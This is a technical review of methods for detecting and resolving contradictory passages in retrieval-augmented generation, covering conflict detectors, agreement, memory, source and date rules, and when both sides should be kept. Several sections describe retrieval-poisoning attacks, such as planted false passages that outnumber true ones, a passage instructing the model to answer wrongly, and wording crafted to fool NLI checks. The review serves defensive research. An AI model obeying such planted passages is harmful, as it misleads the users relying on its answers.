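These four models date from 2024, and the five tested in *MAGIC* are about as old. They were much worse at locating conflicts than at detecting them. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the five, detected a conflict in 83.6% of the pairs but located every conflicting part in only 55.0%. The detection figure is generous, because Lee and colleagues gave credit if a model succeeded in any of three attempts, and every pair contained a conflict, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The reasoning model o1 detected only 68.1%, partly because it tended to answer "no conflict" in ambiguous cases. A prompt that broke the task into steps improved detection in all the cases Lee and colleagues compared.

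A current model does much better on an easier task. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) starts with a claim and has a language model label each document as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant. The claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. For the claim "the Detroit Shock won the 2003 championship", P1 and P2 are supporting, P3 is contradicting, and P4 and P5 are irrelevant, so the method finds the conflict and shows which passages are on each side.

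Gemini-3.5-Flash detected conflicts with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.901 on 2,293 claims from existing datasets, 1,280 of which had conflicting evidence. It raised false alarms on 2.3% of the claims that had no conflict. Of 50 errors examined, 28 were faults in the reference labels, so its true performance is probably better than these figures.

This may not be a big improvement in recall on simple pair contradictions, since Llama 3.3 70B had already found 89% of those without being given a claim. The false alarm rate fell more clearly, from 8.2% to 2.3%, although the tests differ too much for a strict comparison. Self-contradictory documents were still a problem and were involved in 11 of the 22 examined errors that weren't labelling faults. One was an article that argued both ways about whether cats can read human emotions. Liu and colleagues didn't test conditional contradictions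 or ask the model to find a conflict without a claim to start from, so their result doesn't show how well current models handle the full task.

The method checks each claim against each document. With three candidate answers and 20 passages, that takes 60 checks, compared with 190 to check every pair of passages. *ConflictScore* takes its claims from an answer that a model has already written, but a filter could extract candidate answers from the passages first. It would then miss contradictions unrelated to those answers, though that may not matter much for a short factual question.

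### False alarms when few sets contain a conflict

The precision of 0.951 means that nearly every flag was correct in the test by Gokul and colleagues, where nearly two thirds of the sets had a conflict. Precision depends on how common conflicts are, so flags could be less reliable where conflicts are rarer.

With a recall of 0.566, Claude 3 Sonnet flagged about 661 of the 1,167 conflicting sets. For a precision of 0.951, it must also have flagged about 34 of the 700 clean sets, or 4.9%. Write b for the share of sets that contain a conflict, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate. Then

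precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Suppose only 10% of a live system's searches return conflicting passages. Out of 1,000 searches, 100 have a conflict, and the model flags about 57 of them. It also flags about 44 of the 900 searches without one. Precision is then 57/(57 + 44), or about 56%, so nearly half of the flags are wrong even though the model's recall and false positive rate haven't changed. The table applies the same calculation to other conflict rates.

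| Sets with a conflict | Precision, Claude 3 Sonnet | Precision, Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 93% |
| 10% | 56% | 82% |
| 3% | 26% | 55% |

The Gemini column uses the rates from *ConflictScore*, where the model was given a claim to check. These rates are probably optimistic for a filter that has to find conflicts without one.

The right row depends on the collection. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) found conflicts in the Google Search results for about 25% of its unambiguous questions. The share was roughly 20% for "who" questions and almost 40% for "how" questions. For a curated collection, the nearest figure is from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates that 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement in it. This figure can't be used directly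 for b because it is a share of facts. A set of 20 passages contains many facts, which raises the chance of a conflict, but the search also has to return both sides of it. Anyone building a filter should estimate b by labeling a few hundred of their own search results.

The false-alarm rate can also vary between datasets. In *ConflictScore*, it was zero for two of the five datasets and 16% for contested questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. A collection with many passages that only appear to conflict, such as passages about the 2002 and 2003 championships, could easily produce more false alarms than the HotpotQA documents did.

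One remedy is to check every flagged set again with a better model. In the 10% example, the first model flags only about 101 of the 1,000 sets, so the second check takes little computation. If the second model had Gemini's rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, precision would rise to about 98%. Recall would drop from 57% to 51%, because the second model would reject some real conflicts. In practice, the two models will often make mistakes on the same passages, so the gain in precision would be smaller.

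### ConflictRAG

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, also use two models, but they send the second model the pairs that the first is unsure about. The system retrieves five passages, which makes ten pairs, and processes each pair as follows:

1. A sentence encoder turns the question plus passage i into a vector eᵢ of 384 numbers, and does the same for passage j.
2. The system joins four vectors into one list of 1,536 numbers: eᵢ, eⱼ, the absolute difference |eᵢ − eⱼ|, and the product of the two vectors, number by number.
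3. A small neural network uses this list to classify the pair as conflicting or not. A second network assigns it to one of four classes: no conflict, factual, temporal or opinion.
4. If the first network's confidence is below 0.7, GPT-4o-mini reads the two passages and decides instead.

The encoder stays fixed and only the two small networks need training, so the first stage can run without a graphics processor. Training used 3,000 pairs derived from ConflictQA, a dataset whose passages support opposing answers to the same question. The main detection test used 5,000 pairs from 500 questions. For most of these questions, GPT-4o had inserted conflicts into the passages.

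| Detector | Accuracy | Latency | Cost for 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network only | 89.2% | 120 ms | $0 |
| Both stages | 90.8% | 845 ms | $12.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 95.1% | 2,340 ms | $34.00 |

The small network detects conflicts surprisingly well, even though it never compares the two texts word by word. It may have learned partly from signs of machine-written text, which Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge could be present in their inserted conflicts. Detection still worked reasonably well on AmbigQA, a set of naturally ambiguous questions. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.4% there, compared with 88.7% on the main test.

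The case for the second stage is weaker. The small network classifies 73% of the pairs and GPT-4o-mini the other 27%. Choosing that 27% at random would give an expected accuracy of 0.73 × 89.2% + 0.27 × 95.1% = 90.8%, the same as the system achieved. Choosing the pairs by confidence therefore seems not to have improved accuracy. Either the small network's confidence doesn't indicate where it is wrong, or GPT-4o-mini also makes more errors on the pairs that the network tends to get wrong. With only five passages, checking every pair with GPT-4o-mini cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 2.6 cents and avoided almost half of the two-stage system's errors.

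False alarms also add up over the pairs. The reported precision (92.1%), recall (85.6%) and accuracy imply that the two-stage system wrongly flags about 5% of the pairs that don't conflict. If the errors were independent, a clean set of five passages, which has ten pairs, would have around a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure is probably lower, because one confusing passage affects four of the ten pairs. The average number of false alarms is the same either way, at about one for every two clean sets of five passages and about ten for each clean set of 20. With 20 passages, a filter that removed a passage after every flag would remove many good ones, so the detector would need a much stricter threshold or a second check on each flagged pair.

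The system also checks whether the passages conflict with GPT-4o-mini's memory by having the model answer once without them and once with them, then comparing the answers. This check was 81% accurate on 100 examples.

### MIRAGE

A passage can contain one false sentence and many true ones. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, therefore compare individual sentences, which they treat as claims, and connect them in a graph. The method needs no training of its own and works in six steps:

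1. It splits the 20 retrieved passages into sentences and keeps up to 120 of them.
2. It selects pairs of sentences from different passages that share enough words. The overlap is the number of distinct words in both sentences divided by the number in the shorter one, and it must be at least 0.62.
3. An NLI model estimates the probability that one sentence entails or contradicts the other. The support weight is max(0, 2p − 1), where p is the probability of entailment, and the contradiction weight is simply the probability of contradiction. The larger weight decides whether the link counts as support or contradiction.
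4. For the eight top-ranked claims, it searches again with words such as "myth", "false" and "correction" added to the claim, and penalises claims that the new passages contradict.
5. It gives each claim a score s(c) based mainly on the number of claims that support it, with smaller contributions from the source's web domain and the search ranking. It then looks for a subset S with a high value of

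   F(S) = sum of s(c) over the claims in S + sum of (support − contradiction) over the links within S

Finding the best subset is computationally intractable, so the method removes claims one at a time as long as each removal raises F. Finally, the answering model receives the remaining claims only if at most 98% of their links are contradictions and they come from at least two web domains. Otherwise, it answers from memory.

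In a sample of questions where half the passages were false, the word-overlap test in step 2 reduced the average number of comparisons from 971 to 38. But the test can also skip useful comparisons, as the WNBA example shows. P2 and P3 share six of the seven distinct words in P2, so the method compares them and can detect the contradiction. P1 and P3 share only four of nine, so it never compares them. P1 and P2 also share too few, four of seven, so the method doesn't count P1 as support for P2. It would then drop either P2 or P3 based on their web domains and search rankings, and could keep P3.

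Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap test misses paraphrases. Requiring the two sentences to come from different passages also excludes contradictions within a single passage, and comparing only two sentences at a time excludes conditional contradictions. The NLI model's labels matched human labels for 91% of 150 pairs, but it identified only 71% of the pairs that people had marked as unsupported. *ArbGraph*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), builds a similar graph from "atomic claims" (single facts extracted from the documents) instead of whole sentences.

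To test MIRAGE, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages to include small factual errors. When half the passages were false, GPT-4o-mini's factuality score for long answers rose from 53.9 without MIRAGE to 83.4 with it. The score was 75.9 with no passages and 85.3 with only clean ones. The gate had the model answer about half of these questions from memory, so the improvement comes partly from ignoring the search results altogether.

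When every passage was false, the gate blocked all the questions. It probably didn't do this by counting contradictions, because the 98% limit would let through a graph with 49 contradictions and one supporting link. Removing the contradiction check lowered the score in this setting by 4.9%, while removing the two-domain requirement lowered it by 26.5%. The instructions for rewriting passages prohibited web addresses, and MIRAGE assigns every passage without an address to a single "unknown" domain. If the rewritten passages lost their original addresses, they would all have failed the two-domain requirement, whatever they said. The perfect blocking rate is therefore weak evidence that the graph can detect when every passage is false. The gate also blocked 12.8% of questions when all the passages were clean, which would be a substantial loss for a collection that rarely contains errors.

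## Deciding which of the conflicting passages to remove

If P3 contradicts P1, then P1 also contradicts P3, so even a perfect detector would only establish that the two can't both be true. That alone gives the filter no reason to delete P3 rather than P1. Deleting both doesn't help, because anyone could then erase a fact from the system's answers by adding one passage that contradicts it.

A filter therefore also needs a rule for choosing which of the conflicting passages to remove. Published filters rely on how many passages agree, on what a model learned in training, or on where and when a passage appeared. Any of these criteria can favour false passages, but they tend to do so in different kinds of collection.

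### Agreement and search rank

The simplest rule is to keep the answer that most passages support. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, turn this into an exact procedure and use the search ranking to settle ties:

1. The answering model answers the question from each passage alone. Passages that produce "I don't know" drop out.
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.5, the program links the two passages.
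3. The program finds the largest set of passages with no links between them, which graph theorists call a maximum independent set. For 20 passages it has to check about a million subsets, which takes milliseconds.
4. If several sets are equally large, the program compares them rank by rank and takes the one with the better-ranked passages first, so {1, 2, 3} beats {1, 2, 5}.
5. The answering model receives only the passages in the chosen set.

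Comparing short answers avoids the problem that MIRAGE had with P1 and P3, which contradict each other but share few words. *RADAR* (2026) also compares one answer per document. Generating the separate answers raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with ten passages and Mistral-7B, a small open model.

In the WNBA example, P3 contradicts P1 and P2, and there are no other contradictions. The largest consistent set is {P1, P2, P4, P5}, so the filter removes P3. (Step 1 would probably also drop P4 and P5, since neither names the 2003 champion, but P3 would still lose by two to one.)

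If two more passages, P6 and P7, also state that the Sparks won in 2003, the largest set containing the true passages still has four members, but {P3, P4, P5, P6, P7} has five. The filter therefore keeps all three false passages and removes P1 and P2. With only one extra false passage, the two sets would tie at four, and the filter would keep the true passages only because P1 has the best rank.

A misreading in step 1 can also change the result. If the model overlooks the year in P5 and answers "Los Angeles Sparks", P5 counts as support for P3. The true and false answers then have two supporting passages each, even though only one passage is false.

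#### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose the search returns k passages and an attacker has corrupted k′ of them. Shen and colleagues prove that if the NLI model is perfect and k′ < k/2, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of clean passages. The clean passages don't contradict each other, so they form a consistent set with more than k/2 members. A consistent set that includes a corrupted passage can't include any clean ones, so it has at most k′ members, which is fewer than k/2.

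This assumes that every corrupted passage contradicts every clean one. P4 is clean but contradicts nothing, so it can't help outvote P3. Clean passages have to be the majority among the passages that answer the question, which can be a small part of the search results. In the datasets that Shen and colleagues used, the correct answer appeared word for word in only 26% of the retrieved passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, or two to three passages out of ten. Three or four planted passages could outvote them while making up well under half of the total.

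Their other main theorem allows for NLI errors. Let m = k − k′ be the number of clean passages, ε₁ the chance that the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction between two clean answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between a clean and a corrupted answer. The theorem requires k′ ≤ k/5 and, for some constants 0 < μ < 1/2 and 0 < δ < 1,

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e ≈ 2.718. Under these conditions, the chance that the largest set contains a corrupted passage shrinks exponentially as k grows.

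With ten passages, two of them corrupted, m is 8. Choosing μ = 1/4 then requires ε₁ to be below about 3% and ε₂ below about 23%. With 20 passages and the same μ, the limit on ε₁ falls to about 1.6%. The guarantee applies when k is large, but a larger k also requires a more accurate NLI model. The model that Shen and colleagues used was correct about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores don't translate directly into ε₁ and ε₂, but they suggest that keeping ε₁ below 3% would be difficult.

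The proof also assumes that the NLI model's errors are independent, but an attacker who finds wording that the model misclassifies would probably cause errors when it compares that wording with every clean passage.

A simulation is more informative for a filter of realistic size. With ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%, the largest set almost never included a corrupted passage until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were corrupted. However, these totals count only passages that answer the question, and the simulated errors were independent.

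#### How much the contradictions contribute

Shen and colleagues corrupted one of ten passages and placed it at the top or bottom of the ranking. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when the corrupted passage contained a false statement.

| Dataset | Filter | No attack | False passage first | False passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
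| Natural Questions | None | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

The filter barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack and recovered most of the lost accuracy when there was one. But another of their experiments raises doubts about how the filter recovers it. They attacked Mistral-7B with a passage containing instructions to give a wrong answer, and randomly reversed some of the NLI verdicts. When each verdict has a 0.5 probability of being reversed, the verdicts are random, so the graph contains no information about which answers conflict.

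| Position of the malicious passage | No filter | Filter with coin tosses | Filter with real verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 68% |
| Last | 12% | 51% | 60% |

When the malicious passage was in last place, replacing the filter's verdicts with coin tosses still produced 39 of the 48 points gained. Most of that gain must therefore have come from something other than the verdicts, probably from removing passages that don't answer the question and favouring those near the top. When the malicious passage was in first place, the rank tie-break helped the attacker, and the real verdicts provided most of the gain. A fair test of this filter needs to compare it with one that only removes unhelpful and low-ranked passages.

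Rank also deserves some scepticism as evidence of reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker will find it hard to reach the top of the results because search engines have had more than two decades to learn to resist manipulation. In their experiments, however, they reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, because the search snippets were often cut off. The new order no longer measured how trustworthy a page was, and a false passage can easily be highly relevant. Many RAG systems include such a reranker, so a builder who wants to use rank as evidence should save the search engine's original order.

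For 50 passages, Shen and colleagues sample pairs instead of checking every subset. The system draws 20 pairs, with better-ranked passages more likely to appear. It answers the question using each pair, then applies the same graph to the 20 answers. In one test with Mistral-7B, the malicious passage entered the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. Selecting the malicious passage didn't always lead to a wrong answer. The attack success rate on RealtimeQA was roughly 22% at rank 1 and 1% at rank 50.

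Another attack targeted the NLI model. Its planted passage made the answering model output "A or B", where A was true and B false. NLI models rarely classify that answer as contradicting "A". When the passage ranked first, it got into the selection more often (72.4%), but accuracy didn't fall because the answering model still often answered A.

The agreement rule can fail without an attacker. Just after a fact changes, most pages about it are out of date. If four pages give the old number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage and one gives the new number, the filter removes the new one. The rule also counts copies as separate votes, so an error that several websites took from one article can outnumber a correct original.

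### The model's own memory

A model that remembers the 2003 season could still reject P3, P6 and P7 when they outnumber the true passages. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use memory for this purpose. Their system first groups the passages by similarity and removes clusters that are suspiciously alike, since an attacker's passages often resemble each other. A conflict stage then handles whatever remains:

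1. The model writes up to 50 words in answer to the question from memory, or replies "I don't know".
2. The same model receives this text along with the passages. It brings together the consistent information and excludes passages that are irrelevant, conflicting or manipulative.
3. It then receives both the consolidated information and its own text, with a warning that the external information may be untrustworthy, and gives the best answer it can.

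The table shows accuracy with one planted passage among about five, using PoisonedRAG, a published method for writing such passages.

| Model | Dataset | No passages | Clean passages, no filter | One planted, no filter | One planted, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 70% | 71% | 26% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 38% | 71% | 27% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 76% | 76% | 56% | 83% |
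| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 64% | 82% | 52% | 84% |

On Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell from 73% to 9% for Llama and from 39% to 4% for GPT-4o. Nearly all of this drop came from the conflict stage. With clustering alone, Llama's attack success rate was still 50%, because a single planted passage has no similar passages to cluster with.

Clustering matters more when there are several planted passages, but it also removes clean ones. When Zhou and colleagues tested it with their best embedding model and no planted passages, it discarded 15% of the passages for Natural Questions and 29% for MS-MARCO, a set of questions from web searches.

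In step 2, the model also judges passages partly by style, because it is instructed to exclude documents that give a specific answer without context. P2 is true but gives its answer without context, so a model that followed the instruction literally could remove it. An attacker who knows the rule can get around it by adding some context.

#### Does memory defeat the purpose of retrieval?

A filter that relies on its model's memory over the passages could undo the benefit of retrieval, though gaps in that memory affect the filter differently from errors in it.

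When the model can't answer a question from memory, it can't use memory to judge the passages, so the filter has to rely on agreement or some other rule. HotpotQA comes closest to testing this, because Llama answered only 38% of its questions without passages. With clean passages, it answered 71% without a filter and 74% with TrustRAG, so consulting memory didn't make the model discard the new information.

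However, when Zhou and colleagues planted enough false passages to fill the search results, Llama with TrustRAG still answered 67% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 38% from memory. Some true passages may still have got through, or TrustRAG's prompts may help the model recall facts that it doesn't recall when asked the plain question. If the prompts explain the result, the model knew more than the 38% suggests, and HotpotQA is a weaker test of unfamiliar facts.

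*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) introduces DRQA, a benchmark whose answers are invented private facts. Each set of retrieved documents contains the right answer and plausible contradictions. No model can have learned these answers in training, so the memory rule can't tell the right answer from the contradictions. The same is true of most facts in a company's internal files.

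When the model remembers a wrong answer, the result depends on whether a false passage contains the same mistake. Suppose memory matches the true side in a share r of conflicts and the false side in a share w. If the filter keeps whichever side matches memory, the share of these decisions that are correct is

r / (r + w)

An attacker's false answer is often arbitrary, so it will seldom match the model's own mistakes. If r is 70%, about what Llama scored from memory on Natural Questions, and w is 1%, the filter chooses correctly 99% of the time. An outdated passage is harder to filter out, because the model may have learned the old fact from the same or similar pages. If the fact changed after training, r is close to zero, and the filter will nearly always keep the outdated passage.

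The objection is therefore right about recent changes, but much weaker for planted falsehoods about settled facts. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they don't cover the dangerous case, where a fact changed after training, because their three datasets date from 2018 and 2019, well before the models' training ended. A builder could limit the damage by relying on the model's memory only for questions about facts settled before its training data ended, like the result of the 2003 season.

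#### SeCon-RAG and ReliableRAG

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, combine memory with other checks. A language model extracts each passage's entities, its intent (the purpose of the passage) and the relations between the entities. From P3 it might extract the Los Angeles Sparks and the Detroit Shock as entities and "beat" as the relation. The conflict filter then uses this information to judge three kinds of consistency:

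- whether the passage fits the question
- whether it is coherent with the other retrieved passages
- whether it agrees with the model's internal knowledge

P3 is about who won the 2003 finals, so it passes the check against the question. It fails the check against the other passages, but so do P1 and P2, because they contradict P3. The model can choose between them only by counting passages or relying on its memory. The extracted structure may make a conflict easier to see, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.

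An earlier stage removes planted passages by clustering the passages and comparing them with a few documents that people have checked. Si and colleagues found that clustering alone discards useful passages, so this stage deletes a passage only if both tests flag it. They report better results than earlier defences, including TrustRAG, across five models and three datasets.

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to smaller pieces of text. The system breaks each document into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Los Angeles Sparks; won; 2003 WNBA Finals). A language model gives every triple a credibility score in advance. When a question arrives, the system combines this score with the triple's similarity to the question and keeps the highest-scoring triples. To answer questions that take several steps, it links triples into chains and searches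 again after each step.

This lets the system drop one false statement and keep the rest of the passage. It also reduces the computation needed for each question, because the credibility scoring happens in advance. But the evaluator scores the parts of a triple without relying on a date or publisher, so in practice ReliableRAG must depend largely on what the evaluator learned in training, a weakness it shares with other methods that rely on memory. A triple that was true when the system scored it may also be out of date by the time someone asks the question.

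### Source

People often settle a contradiction by looking at who published each claim. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. GPT-4o wrote the test documents in the style of seven sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia down to Reddit, 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy writing. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models couldn't check the claims against memory. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, and a character in a story recalls it as $9.5 billion.

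The benchmark's three tasks require a model to refuse to answer when its only relevant source is untrustworthy, follow the more trustworthy source when two disagree, and write a summary that leaves out information from the untrustworthy source. Every prompt includes an instruction to judge the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

Refusing was the hardest task. Every model repeated the untrustworthy information more than 35% of the time, and most almost always did. Models, particularly reasoning models, did much better when they also had a reliable source, but none was consistently right. So if a filter removes too much and leaves P3 as the only passage with an answer, the answering model will probably repeat that answer, even if its source is plainly bad.

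When asked separately, the models could correctly identify the better sources, but their answers didn't always reflect this. A filter can avoid this problem by using the model only to rate the sources and ordinary code to delete the passages with low ratings. The best models in the study were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may do better, but larger models within the same family weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

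Differences in style may also have made the sources of the synthetic documents easier to tell apart. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a small contradictory detail into both. Models generally did worse than on the synthetic documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest this is because the paired articles were more similar in style. An attacker can imitate a newspaper's style, so the filter should get the source from the system's own records instead of inferring it from the text.

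*AuthorityBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence for a filter. In its experiments, language models ranked documents by relevance, usefulness for the question or the authority of their source, and only the top few went to the answering model. All the filters helped, but ranking by authority helped most. That advantage may be smaller on other data, because the experiments used the benchmark's own dataset, which was built around authority. Ranking by authority also doesn't help choose between passages from the same source, such as successive versions of a company's travel policy.

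### Date

Keeping the newest passage is the natural rule when the conflicting passages are successive versions, and it is usually right for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage. It could easily be wrong for the 2003 championship, because P1 might be a newspaper report from that year and P3 a blog post from last week.

Newer pages can also mislead when they answer a slightly different question. Hu and colleagues included such pages in their tests because a model can mistake them for updates and dismiss the correct older page as outdated. A date filter should first check that both passages are about the same subject and the same point in time. It also needs dates that an author can't easily change.

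#### When the record of replacements is incomplete

Contracts, regulations and technical standards sometimes come with a record of which document replaced which, and when. This is better than a publication date, and if the record is complete, a filter can find replaced documents without a language model. But such records often have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when a model relies on an incomplete record.

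Shah and colleagues used 48 replacements among Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define many internet standards. For each, they wrote an answer that cited the replaced RFC and asked a model to judge whether the answer was correct on a given date. The model always received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentences that stated the replacement. In some runs it also received a line from the record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the links from that record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the replaced RFCs as "in force".

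The table shows how many of those 24 faulty citations each model caught. A catch counted only if the model gave replacement as the reason.

| Model | From the texts alone | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Gemini could work out nearly every replacement from the documents, but it almost never did so when the record contradicted the documents. The drop also appeared when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the links. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help.

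Shah and colleagues got better results from two other changes, which were describing the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger and warning that the record was incomplete. With either change, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the lost catches, but Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13. The evidence is weaker for Claude than for Gemini and GPT-5.5 because Claude had fewer catches to recover.

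An RFC can update part of an older one without replacing it, but models given only the texts sometimes treated these updates as replacements. Every update they wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the older document. The models seem to have taken similarity as a sign of replacement, which would be a particular risk in a collection of forms or policies that share a template. When the warnings restored the correct detections that had been lost, false alarms of this kind also returned.

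The study tested models that check finished answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to a filter. The situation is similar, though, because a filter may also receive an old and a new version with metadata about them. The results suggest having ordinary code remove every document that the record marks as replaced, then having the model compare the remaining texts without being told that any of them is in force. In this test, the code would catch the 24 faults whose links survived and Gemini would catch 23 of the other 24, for a total of 47 out of 48. Giving Gemini the incomplete record instead would limit the total to about 25.

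### Matching the rule to the collection

The rules make different mistakes, so a second rule can be used to check the first. In the version of the WNBA example with three false passages, choosing by agreement gives the Sparks, while choosing by a model's memory probably gives the Shock. That disagreement is a good reason not to delete anything automatically. But a second rule adds little protection if it shares the first one's weakness. Agreement and memory can both lead to an outdated fact, since the web pages and the training data may be equally old.

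The table lists suggested starting points for different collections. Nobody has compared all of these rules on the same data, so a builder should test the chosen rule on conflicts from their own collection.

| Collection | Rule to try first | Why it fits | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages about settled facts | Agreement, checked against memory | Correct accounts are usually common, and the model often knows the answer | False or copied passages outnumber the true ones that answer the question |
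| Web pages about changing facts | Date, after checking that the passages answer the same question | Most errors are old values | Old pages with new dates |
| Policies, laws and standards with versions | Lookup in the record of replacements, then comparison of the texts | A replacement often leaves a record | Missing links, and updates that look like replacements |
| Private facts without versions | Source, such as the department responsible | The model has no memory of the facts, and few passages may cover each one | Missing or incorrect ownership records |
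| Collections that outsiders can edit | Memory for settled facts, verified source for the rest | An attacker can add many passages and choose their dates | Facts that changed after training, and compromised trusted accounts |

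## Recognising conflicts in which every side should be kept

Often both sides of a conflict are right, or nobody knows which is. The rules for choosing between conflicting passages don't fit these cases, because they depend on one side being wrong. Of the 458 queries that Cattan and colleagues collected, 297 returned differing answers. In 115 of these the answers were all compatible, and the rest involved the disputes, outdated pages and misinformation described earlier. A good answer covers every side for the compatible queries and the disputes, which together make up 230 of the 297 (77%). Only the other 67 involved outdated pages or misinformation that a filter should remove, so a filter that deleted one side of every disagreement would usually have made the answer worse.

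### Ambiguous questions, open disputes and different dates

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* uses the example of a user asking when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. If the search returns four pages about the player and one about the professor, a filter that keeps the majority answer removes the page about the professor. Methods that compare short answers, as ReliabilityRAG does, are especially prone to this mistake, because "1963" and "1956" look contradictory without the text that identifies the two men.

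An ordinary word can be as ambiguous as a name. "The biggest airport in the world" can mean King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia, which has the largest area, or Atlanta's airport, which has the most passengers.

In an open dispute, removing one side makes the question look settled. Cattan and colleagues give the example of fasting for people with diabetes, which some pages recommend on the basis of small studies and another page advises against. Answering models already tend to give a single viewpoint in such disputes or strongly favour one. With a standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode presented the disagreement properly for only 36.2% of the disputed queries. If a filter removes one viewpoint, even a careful model can't present it.

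Claims about different times or scopes can also look like contradictions, as P5 and P1 do in the WNBA example. These cases are harder to recognise when a search snippet leaves out the context. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave several years, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, these dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. A filter should therefore read the surrounding text before it compares two dates.

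Finally, the filter can't resolve some conflicts. Two undated pages in a company's wiki may name different people as the owner of a system, with nothing to show which is right. If the filter guesses, it will be wrong about half the time, and discarding one page will also remove the evidence that the owner is uncertain.

### Four questions before a removal

A filter can avoid most of these mistakes by answering four questions about each pair of competing claims. It removes a claim only if all four answers are yes, and "can't tell" counts as no.

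| Question | Claims that fail it | Why both should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Same entity? | Michael Jordan was born in 1963; Michael Jordan was born in 1956 | They are two people |
| Same time? | The Sparks won the title in 2002; the Shock won it in 2003 | They are two seasons |
| Same scope? | The biggest airport is King Fahd; the biggest airport is Atlanta | One is about area, the other about passengers |
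| Settled fact? | Fasting helps people with diabetes; people with diabetes shouldn't fast | The research and the advice disagree |

P1 and P3 pass all four tests, since both name the winner of the same championship in the same year and the result is a matter of record. Passing shows only that at least one claim is wrong. The filter still needs a rule, such as one based on date or source, to choose which to remove, and it should keep both if the choice isn't clear.

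Whether a newer figure replaces an older one depends on how the older one is worded. "As of May 2022, 258 people had visited the International Space Station" stays true after the number rises. A "current" count of countries with same-sex marriage describes the present, so a newer figure can replace it.

A filter that requires four yeses will also miss some false claims. If it answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise 66% (0.9⁴) of the conflicts in which removal is right. When the correct answer to exactly one question is no, it will wrongly remove something 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9³). When the correct answer to two questions is no, that rate falls below 1%. Across the 297 queries above, the filter would make about 44 justified removals and up to 17 unjustified ones.

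Breaking the decision into separate questions can cause errors. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 11 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. When asked directly which of five types a conflict belonged to, the models were right for 50.0% to 67.0% of 406 queries from Cattan and colleagues' set. Asking five yes/no questions instead and combining the answers in code lowered every model's accuracy, by 10 to 24 points.

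Khatri and colleagues traced part of the problem in one model, Jev 1.13. When asked whether all the answers could be correct, it was almost as likely to answer yes for disputes as for compatible answers, and so it misclassified 89 of 102 disputes. This confusion would do a filter little harm, because both types call for keeping every side. The model also leaned towards yes when asked whether some results were incorrect, whatever the type of conflict. That bias is more dangerous, because a filter that relied on such answers would delete far too much. Khatri and colleagues' questions differ from the four above, and their models didn't reason in writing, so a builder should test both formats on labelled conflicts from their own collection.

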